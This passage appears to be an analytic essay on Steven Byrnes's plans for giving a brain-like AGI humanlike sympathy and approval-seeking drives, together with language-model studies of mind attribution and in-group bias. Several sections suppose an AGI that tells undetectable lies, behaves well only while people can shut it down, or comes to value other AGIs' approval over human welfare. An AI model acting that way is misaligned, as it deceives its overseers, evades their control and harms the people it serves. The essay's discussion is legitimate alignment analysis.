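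The other bad inference is that someone who can't plan can't feel. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) repeats a prediction that the gap between AGI and people could become like the gap between people and mice. People don't expect mice to make long-term plans, yet scientists study pain in mice because they think mice feel it. Even a very wide gap in ability need not prevent one creature from recognizing another's feelings. But this recognition often does little to help the mice, which again suggests that indifference is a bigger danger than mind denial.

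Stewart quotes the view that what matters morally about a creature is whether it can experience pleasure or pain, not how intelligent it is. He then argues that machines can never feel, because feeling requires a biological nervous system, and that a being without feelings can never fully understand suffering. He compares such a machine to a psychopath who has learned to imitate empathy. He mostly asserts, without demonstrating, that nobody could simulate a nervous system. Byrnes disagrees that machines can never feel, and expects a brain-like AGI to be conscious whether or not its designers want that.

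If he were right, people would have more feeling than the AGI, and the AGI might have trouble noticing this. Jeroen Vaes and Maria Paola Paladino found that people judge traits more human when told that their own group has them. An AGI that used itself as the standard in the same way might rank others by how well they planned and give little weight to feeling, a capacity it lacked.

Byrnes's design partly addresses this concern. He considers giving the AGI humanlike emotions, so that it learns what distress is from its own. He currently prefers to have programmers label its concepts of human emotions, so that signs of distress could trigger a negative reward even in a machine that had never been in pain. Whether the machine would "understand" suffering in Stewart's sense is a separate question from whether it would act to prevent it.

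### Reasons to expect it to keep caring

An AGI would know far more about human minds than any planter did. It could read medical research, diaries and slave narratives. If it believed that people hardly minded losing a child, it would predict bereaved parents' behavior badly and have reason to correct itself. Byrnes expects that a smart AGI would not hold false beliefs for long. This is a strong argument that an AGI would not persist in the kind of mind denial Thomas Jefferson expressed about grief.

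This argument is weaker against the other failures, because the circuit reacts to an impression rather than a considered opinion. Byrnes repeatedly uses the word "visceral" for the failure to register a person. A commuter may agree that the homeless man outside the station is cold and unhappy and still feel nothing as he walks past. An AGI could likewise describe human grief perfectly and still not react to it.

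Byrnes proposes leaving out the hostile drives, which would remove one failure. He thinks the AGI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that leaving out a major human emotion might interfere with how the circuit briefly simulates other people's feelings. He says designers might need to include a little spite after all, perhaps only during training.

Designers might also set a minimum for *A*, so that nobody ever seemed entirely unimportant. The strength of the sympathy would still be hard to choose. Too much could produce a machine that wanted to drug everyone into bliss, and too little would have no effect. Byrnes thinks there should be a workable range between the two, but nobody knows where it is.

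People's love for babies and pets shows that a large gap in ability doesn't prevent sympathy, but it doesn't show that sympathy would extend to every less capable being. Many people who love dogs eat pigs, and few would defend this by saying that dogs are much cleverer. Byrnes thinks that the brain's inborn detectors respond to people and charismatic animals but not to bacteria, and that reactions to flies and bees vary from person to person. Someone who thinks of bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading an essay or because his friends do. In these cases, sympathy depends on how a creature looks and what other people think of it. Parents' devotion to babies may also depend on love, which Byrnes treats as a separate drive and would leave out of an AGI.

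Making the detectors more sensitive would cause other errors. Byrnes's example of a "false positive" is an AGI that cares so much about the welfare of teddy bears that it spends resources on them that people needed. He thinks Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made this kind of error when he tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. A face detector could respond to a photograph, which has no welfare, and miss a real borrower who appears only as an entry in a list of payment dates. Designers would have to teach the AGI which things have welfare, and cultures have not always agreed on that. Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East once reacted to realistic statues as though they were alive.

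### Whether approval survives a huge gap in power

Approval Reward is the main safeguard in Byrnes's plan, but he was unsure for a long time whether it would work when one party has far more power than the other. He presents the problem in his *Notes* as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He can picture this because it might happen. A sufficiently powerful AGI could devise lies that nobody could detect, so it would never picture being caught. On this view, shame keeps people cooperative only when they can catch each other, and people with unchecked power often behave badly.

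The optimist answers that pride doesn't need a real audience, since people care how they would appear to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character who will never find them out. The optimist adds that not everyone with great power goes wrong. Lee Kuan Yew, for example, governed Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes also says he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that his honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest, and that such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the mind develops the right way.

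His own theory gives some reason to worry about that development. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he writes that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. An AGI that thought a hundred times faster than people would do much of its thinking between one human sentence and the next, so such moments would make up only a small part of its life.

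Human atrocities show another difficulty. A person's desire for approval protects a victim only if the people whose approval he wants care about the victim. Christopher Browning argues that the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot Jewish villagers largely because they didn't want to look weak to their comrades. A planter could sell enslaved children and still win his neighbours' respect. If an AGI spent most of its time working with other AGIs and cared what they thought of it, it might come to take pride in efficiency and be embarrassed to waste time on people. Designers could choose whose approval the AGI cared about, as Byrnes proposes, but they would have to make sure that choice held as the AGI learned.

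### Outside the human range

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to argue that an AGI with human social drives would be safe. The easy argument is that the AGI resembles humans in every respect, so whatever is true of humans will be true of it. The hard argument requires a detailed understanding of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody has that understanding yet.

He thinks the easy argument will almost certainly be unavailable. A machine would lack a human body and upbringing, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones. Researchers are also unlikely to recover every detail of the brain's social circuits, and might have to settle for the fraction that explains most of human behaviour. He sees no obvious connection in people between intelligence and kindness. He considers the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist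 William Shockley both brilliant, but Noether thoroughly decent and Shockley the opposite. Even if he saw a connection, he would hesitate to extend it to minds far more intelligent than any human's.

Parents' care for babies and slave traders' indifference both come from within the human range, so both are weaker evidence about an AGI that could fall outside it. An AGI might be more dependable than any human, because designers could remove its spite and set its sympathy high. It might also fail in ways that no human has. An excuse for ignoring people spreads slowly from one prison guard to another, but an AGI that had learned to overlook people could pass the habit to every copy of itself at once.

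Competition could undo careful design too. Byrnes expects that a world with many AGIs would create pressure to replace generous ones with selfish, ruthless ones. A company whose AGI hesitated to profit from people's losses might lose business to a rival whose AGI did not.

### What language models show

Researchers can't test a brain-like AGI, but they have tested language models, the programs trained on huge amounts of text that run today's chatbots. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a questionnaire about the minds of chatbots, robots and other technology, animals, and natural things such as the ocean. They compared the models' answers, which ran from 0 to 10, with those of 500 people.

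The models attributed less mind than people did to all four categories. Their developers had trained them to be safe, which can include discouraging them from claiming to be conscious. When the researchers counteracted this training, ratings rose by about 1.6 points for animals and by 2.1 to 2.3 points for the other three categories. The models still rated animals lower than people did, but they now rated the other categories higher. Their ratings of humans rose by only 0.7 points, a change of borderline statistical significance. The low ratings for animals may therefore be partly a side effect of safety training, and they are weak evidence about how models see people.

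Kim and colleagues suggest that the models have an "AI-centric bias", attributing too much mind to things like themselves and too little to animals. They say this applies with or without safety training. Their averages support this claim only for the altered models, because the ordinary ones rated technology, like animals, below the human average.

They also found that changing how much mind the models attributed to things made no significant difference to how well the models worked out what characters in a story knew or believed. At least in these models, readiness to say that something has a mind can evidently change without affecting skill at tracking mental states. This matters more for a future AGI than the previous result, because it gives a little support to the worry that an AGI could model people accurately without responding to them as people.

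*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports simulations in which programs built on language models favoured those they took to be in their own group over members of another. The bias weakened when their counterparts were described as human, and returned when the programs became unsure whether that was true. This resembles Byrnes's second failure, because the humans' protection depended on the program registering them as human, and people who deal with a machine only through data can't easily prove that they are. Favouritism isn't the same as mind denial, however, and people also show it when psychologists sort them into meaningless groups.

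These findings are weak evidence about a brain-like AGI because language models acquire their behaviour differently. Byrnes titled a July 2026 post "LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL" (reinforcement learning). A program that learns largely by imitating human text may favour its own side because human writers do. Language models also have no counterpart to the circuit Byrnes proposes for sympathy, so they can't show how that circuit would fail. The three models in the questionnaire study were also small models from 2024, far less capable than the best models of 2026.

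A more relevant experiment would give a simple learning program a rough version of the circuit and let it work with simulated partners. Researchers could make the partners slower or less able, hide their faces, or let the program profit from their losses, changing one thing at a time. They would then measure how much distress the program predicted and how much it would give up to prevent that distress. A prediction below the partner's actual distress would resemble mind denial, while an accurate prediction with less willingness to help would indicate indifference. Byrnes doubts that tests in a closed environment would be enough. Power is the hardest condition to reproduce there, and a machine that treats people well while they can switch it off might behave differently once they can't.
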